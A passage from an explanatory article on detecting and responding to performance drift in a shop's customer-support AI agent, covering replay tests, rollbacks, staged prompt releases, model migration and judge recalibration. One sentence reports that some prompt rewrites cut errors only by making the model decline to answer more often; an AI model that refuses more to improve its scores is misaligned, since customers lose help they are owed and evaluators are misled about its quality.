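Replay needs the old model, but *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of their general release. If the old model is gone, the shop still has its logs of that model with the old prompt (90%), and it can run the new model with the old prompt (88%) and the new prompt (78%). The new prompt lowers the new model's score by 10 points, but the shop can't tell whether it would have lowered the old model's score too, because it can't run the old model with the new prompt.

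This gap matters little for the repair, because the shop can choose only among prompts for the new model. It matters more if someone wants to know whether the prompt edit was a mistake from the start. The shop can avoid the problem by running all four combinations while the old model is still available, and by saving enough old trajectories to re-score if the judge changes.

A replay that calls the live refund program would send the customer another 39 euros. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. The shop can use a copy of its database, but it must also restore the original date. A customer who asked for a refund on day 20 had a valid claim in March, but a replay in June would reject it if it used the June date. Using recorded tool results avoids both problems as long as the new run makes the same calls. If the agent asks a different question in the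 replay, nobody knows what the customer would have replied.

### What to do after an alarm

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The old prompt restores success in a replay | Roll back, then release a corrected version in stages |
| New model | Probes sent to the API change, and the old prompt does worse than before | Revise the prompt or choose another model |
| Tool program | Failures follow one tool's results | Repair it, and send affected requests to staff until then |
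| Judge | The anchor scores change | Recalibrate the judge and re-score saved trajectories |
| Requests or policy | The agent is right by current standards | Accept a new reference sample |

A rollback is the fastest response if the shop controls the part that changed. It may be worth doing even before the shop is sure of the cause, since an old prompt is easy to restore and wrong refunds are hard to recover. In the two-by-two example, restoring the old prompt would bring success back to 88% even with the provider's new model still in place. Xie also lists human review and suspending a single feature as responses, so the shop could switch off automatic refunds while order lookups continue.

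A staged release limits the damage from the next edit. If the judge's verdicts arrive a day late, a prompt that lowers success from 90% to 80% causes 200 extra failures when all 2,000 requests use it, but only 10 when 5% of them do. The other 95% also form a control group with the same judge, tools and mix of customers. Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's ability, and to run a broad set of tests on every edit to the system prompt. The slides for *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommend deciding the conditions for a rollback too.

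When the model has changed permanently, the prompt may have to change too. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes running a set of tests on the new model, revising only the prompts that fail, and repeating until all the tests pass. The company Tursio reports that this shortened a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

But a rewrite isn't always necessary. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support system that handled 5.3 million chats a month (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*). One candidate model often broke the required output format until they added examples to the prompt. For another, none of the manual or automatic rewrites they tried was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets. Some made fewer errors on one set only because they declined to answer more often. The shop should therefore test the old prompt on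 the new model first.

Recalibrating the judge means measuring its errors again. Let $a$ be the share of good trajectories it passes, $b$ the share of bad ones it passes, and $s$ the share of all live trajectories it passes. The true success rate is then

$$c = \frac{s - b}{a - b}.$$

Suppose the pass rate on the dashboard has fallen to 85%, and on the anchors the new judge passes 92% of good trajectories and 20% of bad ones. The corrected rate is $(0.85 - 0.20)/(0.92 - 0.20) = 90\%$, so the agent is probably as good as before.

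The correction needs enough failures among the anchors. If only 20 of 200 anchors are failures, the 20% is based on only four cases, and the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The corrected success rate could then be between 85% and 92%. Casey and colleagues dropped one of their three test sets from the calibration because it contained too few wrong answers. The shop should include a much larger share of failures in its anchors than the 10% in live traffic.

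Sometimes the alarm is correct but nothing needs repair, for example when the shop has started selling garden furniture or has deliberately shortened the refund window. Staff should then check a sample of the agent's recent work, as they did in the first accepted month, and make that period the new reference sample. They also have to re-score any anchors the new policy affects and restart the e-processes at 1. The shop should keep the old sample too, so it can still detect slow changes.
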